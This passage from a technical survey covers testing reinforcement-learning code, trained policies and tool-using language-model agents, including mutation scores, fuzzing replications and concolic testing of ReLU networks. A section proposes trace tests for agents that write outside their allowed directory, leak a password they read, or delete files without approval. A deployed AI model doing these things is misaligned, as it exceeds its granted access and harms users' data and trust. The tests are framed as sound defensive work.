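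The oracle can also be wrong. As printed, the rule for an `expectation` step before the update omits the discount on the value of the actions that the agent did not choose, but the textbook formula in the same paper includes it. Tests of SARSA and expected SARSA could not reveal this discrepancy because neither algorithm uses that rule.

Another weakness is that the interpreter's printed update always adds the value of the next state, even after the pole has fallen. This is harmless for a table that starts at zero, because the algorithm never updates the entries for final states. It would matter if somebody extended the interpreter to neural networks. A network can return any number for a fallen pole, so the code must leave that value out, but an unchanged interpreter would accept code that includes it.

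### Four kinds of property

Varshosaz and colleagues distinguish algorithms from problems. A problem consists of an environment, the available actions, the rewards and the rule for ending an episode. Some properties apply to every problem or algorithm, and others to only one.

Their main example is a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. Its position can be any number from 0 to 15 and its velocity any number from 0 to 10, but a table needs a limited number of states. An observation function O rounds both numbers down to multiples of 5, which leaves 12 observable states. The first property, which applies to every problem, is that every state has an observation:

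for every environment state s: O(s) is one of the observable states

Without this, the algorithm could look up a table entry that doesn't exist. Similar properties require that every step leads to an observable state and that no episode starts in a final state.

The second kind of property depends on the problem. A braking car must not roll backwards, so if action *a* can take a moving car from state s₁ to state s₂:

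velocity(s₁) > 0 ⇒ position(s₂) ≥ position(s₁)

In Hypothesis, the test could look like this:

```python
@given(floats(0, 10), floats(0, 10), sampled_from(BRAKING))
def test_car_never_rolls_back(position, velocity, braking):
    assume(velocity > 0)
    new_position, _ = step(position, velocity, braking)
    assert new_position >= position
```

Varshosaz and colleagues report that their first model of the car broke this rule, and the equations of motion printed in their paper still break it. With a time step of 1, a car at position 5 with a velocity of 2 that brakes at 10 moves to 5 + 2 − 5 = 2, when it should stop at 5.2. Its velocity becomes −8, which rounds down to −10. That is not an observable value, so the mistake breaks a general property too. The released code presumably handles this correctly, since it passes the tests.

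The generator matters here, as in any property-based test. The default generator printed in the paper draws the car's position and velocity from between 0 and the largest 64-bit floating-point number. If it draws uniformly, almost every car starts far beyond the obstacle. The test for rolling backwards uses a narrower range, as in the code above.

The third kind of property applies to a whole family of algorithms. For example, every entry in the initial Q-table should be zero:

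for every state s and action a: Q₀(s, a) = 0

This is only a convention. Some developers deliberately start with high values so that the agent tries every action, and the property would fail on their code even though it is correct. The entries for final states must still be zero, because the update rule above relies on that.

The fourth kind is specific to one algorithm or way of choosing actions. Many algorithms use an ε-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. The random choice can also land on the best action, so if A is the set of actions and only one of them is best:

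P(the policy picks another action) = ε·(|A| − 1)/|A|

With two actions and ε = 0.2, an ε-greedy policy should choose the non-best action 10% of the time. The test requires a single best action because a new table contains only zeros, so all the actions tie. If the code breaks ties at random and the test counts only the first action as best, a correct policy with seven actions will appear to choose a non-best action six times out of seven.

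### Testing how often a policy explores

The ε-greedy property concerns a probability, so the test has to estimate it from repeated choices. Varshosaz and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They start with a probability distribution describing what is known beforehand about the rate of non-greedy choices, and update it with the test results. If the starting distribution is Beta, the update only requires adding the counts of non-greedy and greedy choices to its two parameters. Beta(2, 2), which is broad and centred on one half, becomes Beta(2 + k, 2 + n − k) after *k* non-greedy choices out of *n*.

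Suppose the correct rate is 10% and the policy makes 100 non-greedy choices out of 1,000. The result is Beta(102, 902), which puts 94% of the probability between about 8.4% and 12%. That range includes the correct rate, so the policy passes. If the policy had never explored, the range would run from almost zero to about 0.5%, and the policy would fail.

The text of the paper describes this test, but the code printed with it does something weaker. In slightly simplified form:

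```python
other = sum(choose(q, s) != best(q, s) for _ in range(n))
assert beta(2 + other, 2 + n - other).cdf(epsilon) >= 0.94
```

The assertion requires 94% of the probability to lie below ε. It sets no lower limit, so a policy that never explores passes. The upper limit, ε, is twice the correct rate when there are two actions. If the programmer had used 0.3 for ε instead of 0.2, the rate would be 15%, and the policy would still pass more than 99% of the time with 1,000 choices.

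The looser test is less likely to fail correct code. A 94% range misses the correct rate about 6% of the time, so a property that applied that range to 100 random Q-tables would almost always fail correct code. A wider range would make these false failures rare, and more choices per table would keep the test sensitive to wrong rates. Varshosaz and colleagues say they set their thresholds by trial and error.

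### What the mutants showed

Varshosaz and colleagues used Stryker, a tool that makes mutants automatically, to find out how many faults the suite detects. They applied it to eight problems, most of them textbook exercises. The largest, Pumping, is a controller for drinking-water pumps that they developed with a utility company.

| Problem | Observable states | Tests | Mutants detected | Mutants missed | Mutation score |
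|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 92,160 | 31 | 43 | 16 | 73% |
| Mountain Car | 121 | 20 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Windy Grid | 70 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Cliff Walking | 38 | 13 | 31 | 1 | 97% |
| Braking Car | 12 | 17 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Simple Maze | 12 | 15 | 26 | 2 | 93% |
| Golf | 10 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| K-arm Bandit | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The paper summarises these results as more than 90% of mutants caught in 75% of the problems, though the score for Golf is exactly 90%. The two problems with the most states account for 23 of the 27 missed mutants and have a combined score of 74%, against 96% for the other six. Two of the problems with perfect scores had only seven and two mutants.

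Six of the tests are generic, so a developer can apply them to a new problem without writing any properties. Alone, they detected almost half of all mutants, and more than 48% in every problem except Pumping. They mainly caught faults in the observation function and in the rule for ending an episode. The developer still has to write a generator, but the generators for all the problems total only 68 lines of code.

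Many mutants survived because the generators did not produce boundary values. If a mutant changes "position ≥ 10" to "position > 10", the two versions differ only when the position is exactly 10, and a randomly generated decimal number almost never equals 10. The tests would detect such mutants if the generators included boundary values.

In Pumping, some mutants survived because they drew a value from the wrong one of several overlapping ranges. Suppose the demand for water is between 10 and 20 on weekdays and between 15 and 25 at weekends. If a mutant swaps the two ranges, a weekend demand of 17 still looks normal. Varshosaz and colleagues consider tests for such changes infeasible. In this simple example, repeated draws would reveal the fault, since half the weekend values would be below 15. But the more the ranges overlap, the more draws the test needs.

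The scores also leave out important arithmetic faults, such as a wrong sign in an equation of motion, because Stryker cannot change arithmetic in Scala programs. For the algorithms, the researchers made eleven arithmetic mutants with their own script. Scala's type checker rejected five, and the tests detected the other six, three in SARSA and three in expected SARSA. This supports using the interpreter as an oracle, but six sign changes are a very small sample.

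All these results concern small tables and artificial faults, in code the testers wrote themselves. Varshosaz and colleagues expect much of their specification to carry over to neural networks, but say that formally describing the gradient-based updates will take considerably more work.

### Real faults in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classified real faults that occur only in such programs into 11 categories. *muPRL* (2024) built a similar classification from developers' posts and included only six of the 11, one of them under a new name. It left out the others for reasons such as a fault not appearing in the posts, or affecting only people who write an algorithm themselves instead of using a library. A developer writing a new algorithm may therefore need the older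 list.

Classifications of real faults can supply more realistic mutants than swapped operators. *muPRL* makes mutants from its own classification, and *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) uses earlier classifications. Training is random, so even the original program scores differently each time, and the 2023 study found that whether a test detects a mutant therefore depends on how the tester defines detection. Suppose the original always scores about 200, while a mutant scores 400 in half its training runs and 0 in the rest. Both average about 200, so a tester would miss the mutant by comparing averages but detect it by comparing the full distributions.

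Differential testing compares existing implementations, so it does not depend on invented faults. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 video games. PPO is a popular algorithm that trains the policy network directly. Three implementations performed better than humans in 50% of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. The three better ones also differed significantly in nine games. The researchers inspected the source code and concluded that differences there were the main cause.

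A smaller comparison of deep Q-learning programs gives an example of such a difference. These programs normally reduce ε during training, so that the agent explores less as it learns. Stable-Baselines3 starts reducing it immediately, while Dopamine, another library, waits until much later. Both would pass a test of the ε-greedy rule, because each explores at the rate set by its current ε. To detect the difference, a tester needs a property for the whole schedule, such as the value of ε after a given number of steps.

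A disagreement does not show which program is wrong, or whether any of them is. Both schedules for ε are defensible, and published descriptions of algorithms often leave such details open. But the differences can invalidate research. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. When they repeated one study that made this assumption, using another implementation, two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. Their experiments took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so few developers could run such a comparison after every change.

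### Faults between the environment and the trainer

Even if the environment and the algorithm are correct, there may be faults in the code that connects the environment to the trainer, the program that collects the agent's experience and updates the policy. Version 0.4.2 of Tianshou, a reinforcement-learning library, dropped any reward that an agent earned while its opponent was moving. PettingZoo 1.22, a library of environments with several agents, converted some continuous actions to whole numbers, so a push of 0.7 would become 0. Neither fault caused an error message. Both examples come from *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026).

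Gou and Lu inserted up to 23 such faults into the data passing between the two programs in four simulated tasks. For example, they replaced an observation with the one from the previous step, or a reward with zero. The number of wrong values in a run ranged from one to all of them. People usually take a rising score during training as evidence that everything works. A test that required a minimum rise caught at most one run in ten when up to 10% of the values were wrong. Even when every value was wrong, it caught between 33% and 48% of runs, depending on the task.

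Many of the faults probably did little harm to the policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both this check and a comparison with ten fault-free runs, 723 produced policies that scored within or above the normal range in a clean environment. Other faults did serious damage that was not visible in the training log. On one task, every reward is zero or negative, so when Gou and Lu replaced all the rewards with zero, the log showed a perfect score, although the policies actually scored between −1,639 and −1,196.

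A much better check is to test the property that, at every step, the trainer receives the same data the environment sent, and the environment receives the same action the trainer sent. Gou and Lu recorded the data on both sides and compared the records. The comparison detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they tried it, raised no false alarms, and added a median of 3% to the training time on one task. Perfect detection is expected because the inserted faults are by definition differences between the two records. The useful findings are the small increase in training time and the comparison's ability to identify the first wrong step. It cannot detect a fault inside the environment, because both sides then record the same wrong value.

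Gymnasium's own checker, `check_env`, tests whether an environment follows the library's interface before training begins. Such checks would not catch an observation that is one step out of date, because it has the right shape and lies within the allowed range.

A related mismatch can occur when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. One program often generates the text and another updates the model, and each calculates how likely the model was to choose each token. With the same weights, the two probabilities should agree apart from rounding. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) searched 7,075 issues and discussions from seven open-source training frameworks and found 48 reports of failed training. Twelve gave this mismatch as the cause, and 23 gave no cause. Small differences can compound over a long reply. If the second program's probability is 1% lower for every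 token, its probability for a 1,000-token reply is less than 1/20,000 of the first program's.

### Correct code and the wrong reward

A correct algorithm in a correctly programmed environment will still learn the wrong behaviour if the reward favours it. In the braking-car example, the developers want the car to stop before the obstacle without braking too sharply. The reward is −100 for a crash and minus the braking force for any other step, so braking with a force of 5 gives −5.

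In the paper's definition of the problem, an episode ends when the observed velocity is zero. But observed velocities are rounded down to multiples of 5, so a car travelling at 4.999 counts as stopped. If the car starts at position 0 with a velocity of 5, the lightest braking force, 0.001, ends the episode after one step of length 1 with a reward of −0.001. Braking to a complete stop in one step earns −5. A correct implementation of SARSA or Q-learning will therefore learn to brake as lightly as possible, which ends the episode while the car is still moving.

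The problem partly shows up in a test of one generic property, that episodes must not start in a final state, because two-thirds of the random starting states are final under the printed definition. A developer could make this test pass by starting only with velocities of at least 5 and positions below 10, but the agent would still learn not to stop.

The reward also fails to discourage sharp braking, even if the episode ends only when the car has really stopped. Without discounting, braking once at 5 receives the same total penalty as braking twice at 2.5. With γ = 0.9, rolling on for one step and then braking at 5 earns about −4.5, which is better than the −4.75 for braking twice at 2.5. Squaring the braking force in the penalty would give the gentler braking a smaller total penalty in both cases.

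The paper's two properties for this reward do not detect either flaw. They require that, for the same action, a car farther from the obstacle or moving more slowly earns at least as much reward, and the printed reward satisfies both. More suitable properties are easy to write. One would require a car that counts as stopped to have a true velocity of zero, and another would require two gentle braking steps to earn more than one sharp one. But writing them requires knowing what the developers wanted the car to do, which is not in the code or the formal definition of a reinforcement-learning problem.

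## Searching for failures of trained policies and agents

A car that starts two metres from a wall and is heading towards it at 100 km/h will crash whatever its policy does, so the crash is not evidence against the policy. Before attributing a failure to a policy, a tester needs some reason to think that other actions would have avoided it.

The input to such a test is a start state or a whole scenario, such as the positions of all the cars on a road. The policy acts until the episode ends, and the property covers everything that happens during the episode. A rule about single actions would be too strict. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) show this in *MDPFuzz* with a self-driving policy in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran the policy 1,000 times for 100 video frames each and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing a single frame never caused a collision, because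 the policy corrected the error immediately. Even when they forced half the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision.

Pang and colleagues also vary only the start state. If a tester moves other cars halfway through a run, the policy may face a sequence of events that could never happen on a road.

Total reward is a poor substitute for a property because an agent can sometimes earn more by behaving unsafely. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that ignores stop signs, which may arrive sooner and earn more reward. They therefore separate functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little. In the cart-and-pole task, they count leaving the track as a functional fault because it could cause damage, but they do not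 count dropping the pole as one.

### Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

The simplest approach is to generate only scenarios in which some policy could avoid failure. In Pang and colleagues' CARLA tests, the tested car starts at rest and the other cars never cause a crash, so the tested car could always stay safe by not moving. For a simulated walking robot, they put flat ground between any two obstacles. This approach works if the tester knows the environment well enough to write correct restrictions.

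In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use similar restrictions for a parking task, such as requiring that the target space be empty and that the car not start too close to parked ones. As a check, they also resumed training on the scenarios in which their agents had failed. They report that the agents learned to complete these scenarios in all three tasks studied. Success after more training proves that a scenario is solvable, but if an agent still failed, the tester would not know whether the scenario was impossible or the training was inadequate.

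Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for a solution before they test the policy:

1. A search program tries one action after another from the start. Whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries something else.
2. When it reaches the goal, the successful sequence becomes the reference trace. The states on this trace where a different action led the search into a dead end are the boundary states.
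3. Each test replays the trace up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

The reference trace continued safely from every boundary state, so a safe continuation exists from each one. In a random environment, though, the trace may have succeeded by chance. Tappler and colleagues exclude a state only if every policy is certain to fail from it. If the best possible policy survives a particular jump half the time, the test still counts the other half as failures.

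The search also has to repeat each action to find its possible outcomes. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula as ProbTest, which gives 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with probability 0.1. That 90% applies to one outcome of one action, so if there are ten such outcomes, the search finds all of them only about 35% of the time.

In tests of agents trained for 80,000 episodes to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with ten runs per test and 40 steps per run, the agent with the most available actions failed about 38% of the runs from boundary states, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Finding the reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken days on a cluster. Across all agents, training stages and test suites, failure rate and reward had a correlation of −0.7, so agents with higher rewards were usually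 safer, but not always. These failure rates apply to the dangerous places that the search picked out, some of which an agent might never reach in normal play.

Starting a few steps before or after each boundary state exposed further failures. Another group of tests tries every combination of the last few actions before a boundary state. These tests leave the reference trace, so there is no longer evidence that a safe continuation exists. Tappler and colleagues discard a test if its actions consistently end the game, but the remaining tests could still leave Mario alive and already falling into a pit.

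### Comparing with an easier state

A tester can sometimes prove, without any search, that a failure was avoidable. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this, which some of them introduced in 2022, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. A state s′ *relaxes* a state s if every solution for s also works for s′. If the policy succeeds from s but fails from s′, it could have avoided the failure by taking the same actions it took from s.

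Suppose a robot R has to cross a small grid. At each step it moves one column to the right and can also move up or down one row. An X marks a crate.

```
            harder state s       easier state s′

top         .  .  .  X  .        .  .  .  .  .
middle      R  .  X  .  .        R  .  X  .  .
bottom      .  .  .  .  .        .  .  .  .  .
```

In the harder state, the policy moves down on the first step and then follows the bottom row to the other side. In the easier state, where the top crate is missing, it moves straight ahead and hits the remaining crate on its second step. The same route would have worked in the easier state too, so the crash is a fault in the policy, and the tester did not need to plan a route to show this.

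This comparison produces no false positives if the environment is deterministic and the relaxation is valid, but it misses some faults. For example, if the robot crashes from both states, the test is inconclusive, even though there is a clear route along the bottom.

The 2025 version covers reward as well as safety. The policy's expected reward from the easier state s′ should be at least as high as from s. Because episodes can be random, the test runs the policy N times from each state and reports a bug only if s′ earns less in all N paired runs. If the policy does equally well from both states and ties never occur, this happens by chance with probability 1/2^N. Testing 1,000 such pairs of states would produce about 31 false reports with N = 5 and about one with N = 10.

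### Random testing and fuzzing

After settling on an oracle, the tester has to choose scenarios. Drawing them at random is easy and gives an estimate of the violation rate. But if a policy fails in 0.5% of scenarios, 5,000 random runs will find only about 25 failures, and each run may need a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

Fuzzing tries to find more by making small changes to earlier inputs that looked promising. MDPFuzz, the tool built by Pang and colleagues, works like this:

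1. It draws random start states and runs the policy from each one and from a slightly altered copy. The difference in total reward, divided by the size of the alteration, is the start state's sensitivity.
2. It picks a start state with probability proportional to its sensitivity, alters it slightly and runs the policy again.
3. If the policy crashes, the tool records the start state.
4. If not, the tool keeps the altered state for further changes, provided that it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

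To judge how familiar a sequence is, the tool estimates its probability density from the sequences seen so far:

density = p(s₀) × the product over all steps t of p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t)

Behavior counts as new if its density is below a threshold. Like code coverage in ordinary fuzzing, this test is meant to favor inputs that make the policy do something it has not done before.

Pang and colleagues fuzzed five systems for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling. The figures are averages over three runs.

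| System tested | Altered start states | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| CARLA driving, learned from demonstrations | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 |
| Three agents moving to landmarks without colliding | 531,200 | 81 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 6,602 | 124 |

Pang and colleagues did not run random testing for the same time, so these results do not show how many more crashes MDPFuzz finds than random testing. For the first driving policy, the sampling phase found one crash in two hours, which gives a rough comparison. They did compare MDPFuzz with a version that ignored unfamiliar sequences, and reported that the full version found many more crashes.

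### The replication of MDPFuzz

Mazouni et al. (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached a different conclusion about the coverage guidance. They inspected the original code and found serious bugs. In the landmark task, the program stored a reference to each start state instead of a copy. The simulation then changed the stored state as it ran, so the fuzzer altered final states in which the agents had already collided or finished. A property-based test checking that each run leaves its stored input unchanged would have caught this bug.

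Because of a second bug in the same task, the program computed the altered copies for the sensitivity measurement but never used them. In the walking task, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing. The simpler version of the tool existed for only one task, and it still spent time calculating the densities it was supposed to do without.

After fixing the bugs, Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the experiments on the four environments. The simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of them, and MDPFuzz kept its advantage only in CARLA. In the landmark task, they reproduced the original result only when they left at least one bug in place, which suggests that the bugs were present during the original evaluation.

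Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and added random testing and three more environments. They allowed each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiments with five random seeds, or three for CARLA. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven environments. In the seventh, a moon-landing task, all three methods did equally well. The policy there failed from only about 0.5% of start states, and a tester would most want help when failures are that rare. Mazouni and Gotlieb expected a tie if the failures were spread evenly, but a map of four million start states showed that the failures were clustered, so they could not explain the result.

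The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, where MDPFuzz had previously had the advantage. MDPFuzz also took more than twice as long in every environment except CARLA, because it spent more time calculating densities than running the policy. None of the twenty combinations of its other settings that were tested justified the guidance. These results suggest that altering promising start states helps but that using this measure of novelty does not.

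A fuzzer that finds more failures does not necessarily find more kinds of failure. Fuzzers repeatedly return to sensitive start states, so they can report many near-copies of one crash. In CARLA and the landmark task, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers' failures fell mostly into a few clusters.

### Genetic search

Zolfagharian and colleagues built STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search over whole episodes. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate episodes, combines and alters them, and favours the ones that score best. Part of the score comes from a model, trained on earlier episodes, that predicts how likely an episode is to contain a fault.

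STARLA combines two episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of another at a point where their states are similar. It treats two states as similar if, for every action, the agent's Q-values for both states fall into the same interval of width *d*. With *d* = 1, for example, 5.2 and 5.9 match, but 5.9 and 6.1 do not. STARLA saves time by not running the combined episodes during the search, but it has to run the final candidates to check whether they really fail.

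The experiments used two small control tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and going over the left edge counts as a fault. STARLA starts from random episodes, so the comparison depends on whether the tester already has these episodes or must generate them.

| Exercise | Starting episodes | Episodes in budget | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA | Margin |
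|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Cart and pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The margins are statistically significant but modest, and the agents' failures were easy to find. The cart agent left the track in a third of random episodes, so a developer would have noticed the problem after a few runs. The experiment does not show how well STARLA would work on a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, where its failure predictor would have very few examples to learn from.

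Some of STARLA's failures may also be artificial. When the agent departs from the planned episode, the tool gives it the planned state instead of the real one, and keeps the episode if the agent then takes the planned action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by reporting that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of these cases for the cart and 99% for the car. But cosine distance compares only the direction of two vectors, not their length. For example, it is zero between (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), which represent a motionless cart with an upright pole near the centre and near the edge of the track.

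### Learning to predict failures

Training an agent produces thousands of scenarios, each with a record of whether the agent failed. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, uses these records to train a small neural network that predicts failure from a scenario's description. It then alters scenarios to raise the predicted chance of failure, and runs the agent only on those the network rates most likely to fail. The search takes little computation because it uses the network's predictions instead of simulating every scenario.

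The experiments covered a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car driving along a track. Each method produced 100 scenarios per task, searching for 5 seconds per scenario, or 30 seconds for track driving. In the two tasks with random simulators, each scenario ran ten times and counted as a failure only if the agent failed more than half the time. This is a sensible precaution, but it excludes a scenario in which the agent crashes in four runs out of ten.

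Indago found 50% more failures than an earlier method, which draws many random scenarios and uses a predictor to pick the one most likely to fail. Both methods use the predictor, so the 50% measures the gain from Indago's search, not the gain over random testing. Biagiola and Tonella also grouped similar failures together, and by their measures Indago's failures were over 70% more diverse.

The search needs only a rough estimate of which changes make a scenario harder, so the predictor did not have to be accurate. For parking, only 24% of the scenarios it predicted would fail did so, and it identified just 17% of the failures. But a predictor trained on past failures tends to lead the search towards similar ones. Failures from early in training are also not useful to the predictor, because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.

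A well-trained agent provides few failures to learn from, so Indago can instead predict how close the agent came to failing, such as how far a car strayed from the middle of the road. With agents trained in simpler environments, this version found an average of 3 failures in parking, 12 in walking and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 2 from replaying training scenarios. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago to search for varied scenarios as well as likely failures.

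### Training on the failures

Pang and colleagues used the crashes they found to improve the ACAS Xu networks. They labelled the frames of crashing runs by hand with the best action and trained the networks further on these and on ordinary runs. Another 12 hours of fuzzing then found 29 crashes instead of 139. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary start states barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. The second search could find new start states, so the improvement went beyond the crashes used for training. It may still be smaller for crashes that this fuzzer seldom finds.

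Eniser and colleagues search for failures during training. Before training, they generate 500 or 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a state and an easier version of it. After every 2% of training, they test the current policy on all the pairs and add any bug states to a collection. Some later episodes start from this collection instead of the usual start states. The share of such episodes is α(1 − Δ), where Δ measures how much the reward has recently changed from one episode to the next. They set α to 0.5 in five of the six environments and to 0.35 in the other, so at most half the episodes start from bug states, and fewer do when training is unstable.

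They compared this with ordinary training in six simple games and driving tasks, with five training runs each. To keep the comparison fair, they counted bug states among policies that earned similar rewards.

| Environment | Effect on the number of bug states |
|---|---|
| Moon landing | Clearly fewer |
| Highway driving | Clearly fewer |
| Walking to an object | Slightly fewer, mainly in the best policies |
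| Avoiding moving obstacles | Slightly fewer |
| Crossing an intersection | Mixed, with more in one range of rewards |
| Two-legged walking robot | Mixed |

Guided training also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in difficult tasks such as walking, the policy forgets how to handle ordinary starting states while it trains on bug states. In a task with few bug states, it may overfit to them.

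The experiment probably overstates the benefit. As described, the bug counts come from the same pool of pairs that supplied the extra training starts, so a policy could lower its count by learning those states. A second pool, kept out of training, would show whether the improvement carries over to new states.

### Rules about how a task is done

A policy can reach its goal in a bad way, for example by knocking over a glass as it picks up a plate. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) tests robots whose model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual oracle checks only whether the task succeeded. The study adds five metamorphic relations about the execution and concludes that the two kinds of check complement each other. Such a relation might require an arm to follow nearly the same path when somebody adds an irrelevant object at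 the far end of the table. The tester has to decide what "nearly" means, and the study leaves calibrating such thresholds automatically to future work.

Rules can also apply to an agent's predictions. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, tested an agent that plans its moves in a strategy game by predicting their results. Damaged bases never recover in this game, so any plan in which a base gains health contains an error. AI researchers who tried the method found previously unknown flaws in the agent. The method works only if people can read the predicted states, so it can't be used on agents that plan with internal codes.

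### Language-model agents with tools

A language-model agent receives a task in words and carries it out by calling tools, such as a file editor, a calendar or a command line. The list of its calls and their results is an action trace, and a tester can check rules on it in the same way as on a run of a policy. For a coding agent, one such rule is that it never writes outside the directory it was given:

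```python
@given(tasks(), file_trees())
def test_writes_stay_inside(task, files):
    root = make_workspace(files)
    for call in run_agent(task, root):
        if call.tool == "write_file":
            assert call.real_path.is_relative_to(root)
```

The agent can always avoid violating this rule by stopping without writing anything, so every violation is the agent's fault. If the rule is instead that the agent must finish the task, a violation may not be its fault, because a random task may be impossible. The generator can ensure that each task is possible by starting from a finished result and working backwards, for example by inserting a fault into a working program and asking the agent to repair it.

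Most of the difficulty is in recording what the agent did. If the allowed directory is `/work/app`, a test that only compares the beginning of the path will accept `/work/app-old/notes.txt` and `/work/app/../notes.txt`, which are both outside it. A link inside the directory can also point outside it, so the test has to record the file's real location at the time of the call. An agent with a command line can copy a file without calling `write_file`. Comparing the disk before and after the run catches this, unless the agent restores the original contents before it finishes. Logging every write at the operating-system level is more reliable.

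The generator should produce situations in which breaking the rule would help the agent finish its task, such as a project that needs a change to a shared settings file in the parent directory. Otherwise the agent may pass only because nothing in the task called for writing outside the project directory. The agent's choices are also usually random, so, as with any policy, the number of runs limits how strong a conclusion the test can support.

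An agent that does nothing also satisfies the rule, so the tester needs a second property that requires useful work, for example that the repaired program passes its own tests.

When the right result is hard to specify, the tester can compare two runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents under conditions like those of real use, introduces metamorphic relations that compare final states instead of the agent's text. Two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same final state, whatever the agent does or writes along the way. For example, "Book Ana for Tuesday at 3 pm" and "Set up a meeting with Ana, Tuesday 15:00" should produce the same calendar entry. This method accepts different ways of doing a task, but it misses mistakes that the agent makes in both runs, such as choosing the wrong Tuesday or booking nothing at all. It also misses harm that doesn't show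 up in the final states being compared, so it works best together with rules about the trace.

Some requirements concern more than one trace. Suppose an agent must not reveal a password it reads during a task. A rule can search the agent's messages for the password, but the agent might send it backwards or describe it in words. A stronger test runs the agent twice with different passwords, keeps everything else the same, including the random numbers, and requires identical messages. That requirement is a 2-safety property, because a single trace cannot show whether the messages would have been different with another password.

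No trace property can determine whether an action served the user's intent. Suppose two people with identical folders both ask an agent to "delete the old drafts". One means every draft except the latest, and the other means only the drafts from last year. If the agent deletes all but the latest draft for both of them, the two traces are identical, including the instruction. Any property therefore passes both traces or fails both, even though the second person lost drafts they wanted to keep. The tester can instead require the agent to list the files and get the user's approval before deleting them. The trace then includes the user's answer, which a property can check.

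## Concolic testing of neural networks and symbolic execution of simulators

Random testing, fuzzing and genetic search provide information about a policy only by running it. Concolic testing also uses the conditions that a program checks as it runs, which is how DART found a two-message failure that random testing would take half a million years to find. Most trained networks contain such conditions, as branches in the function that each neuron applies to its result, even though every input runs the same lines of code in the same order.

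### A network as a branching program

A neural network's activation function is usually ReLU, which works like an `if` statement on the sign of its input. A neuron is on when that input is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern records which neurons are on for a given network input, and it corresponds to a path through an ordinary program.

Within one activation pattern, each active neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and each inactive neuron outputs zero. The network's output is therefore a linear function of its input, and the path condition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each neuron, which even DART's solver could handle.

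A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons is enough to show the method:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network approves an application if y is above zero and refuses it otherwise. It has four activation patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Path condition | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |
| On | Off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
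| Off | On | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| On | On | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1 − 2x₂ |

The tester starts from the input (0.2, 0.6), which leaves both neurons off, and wants the nearest input that switches on h₁ alone. If d is the largest change to either coordinate, the problem is to minimise d subject to:

|x₁ − 0.2| ≤ d, |x₂ − 0.6| ≤ d, x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1

At the start, x₁ is 0.4 below x₂. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount closes the gap with the smallest d, which is just over 0.2. One answer is (0.401, 0.399), where h₁ is 0.002 and the network's output is "approve". Minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities is called linear programming, and standard solvers do it quickly.

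An attack that follows the gradient of y would not move from the same starting point, because y is zero at every input near (0.2, 0.6), so its gradient there is also zero.

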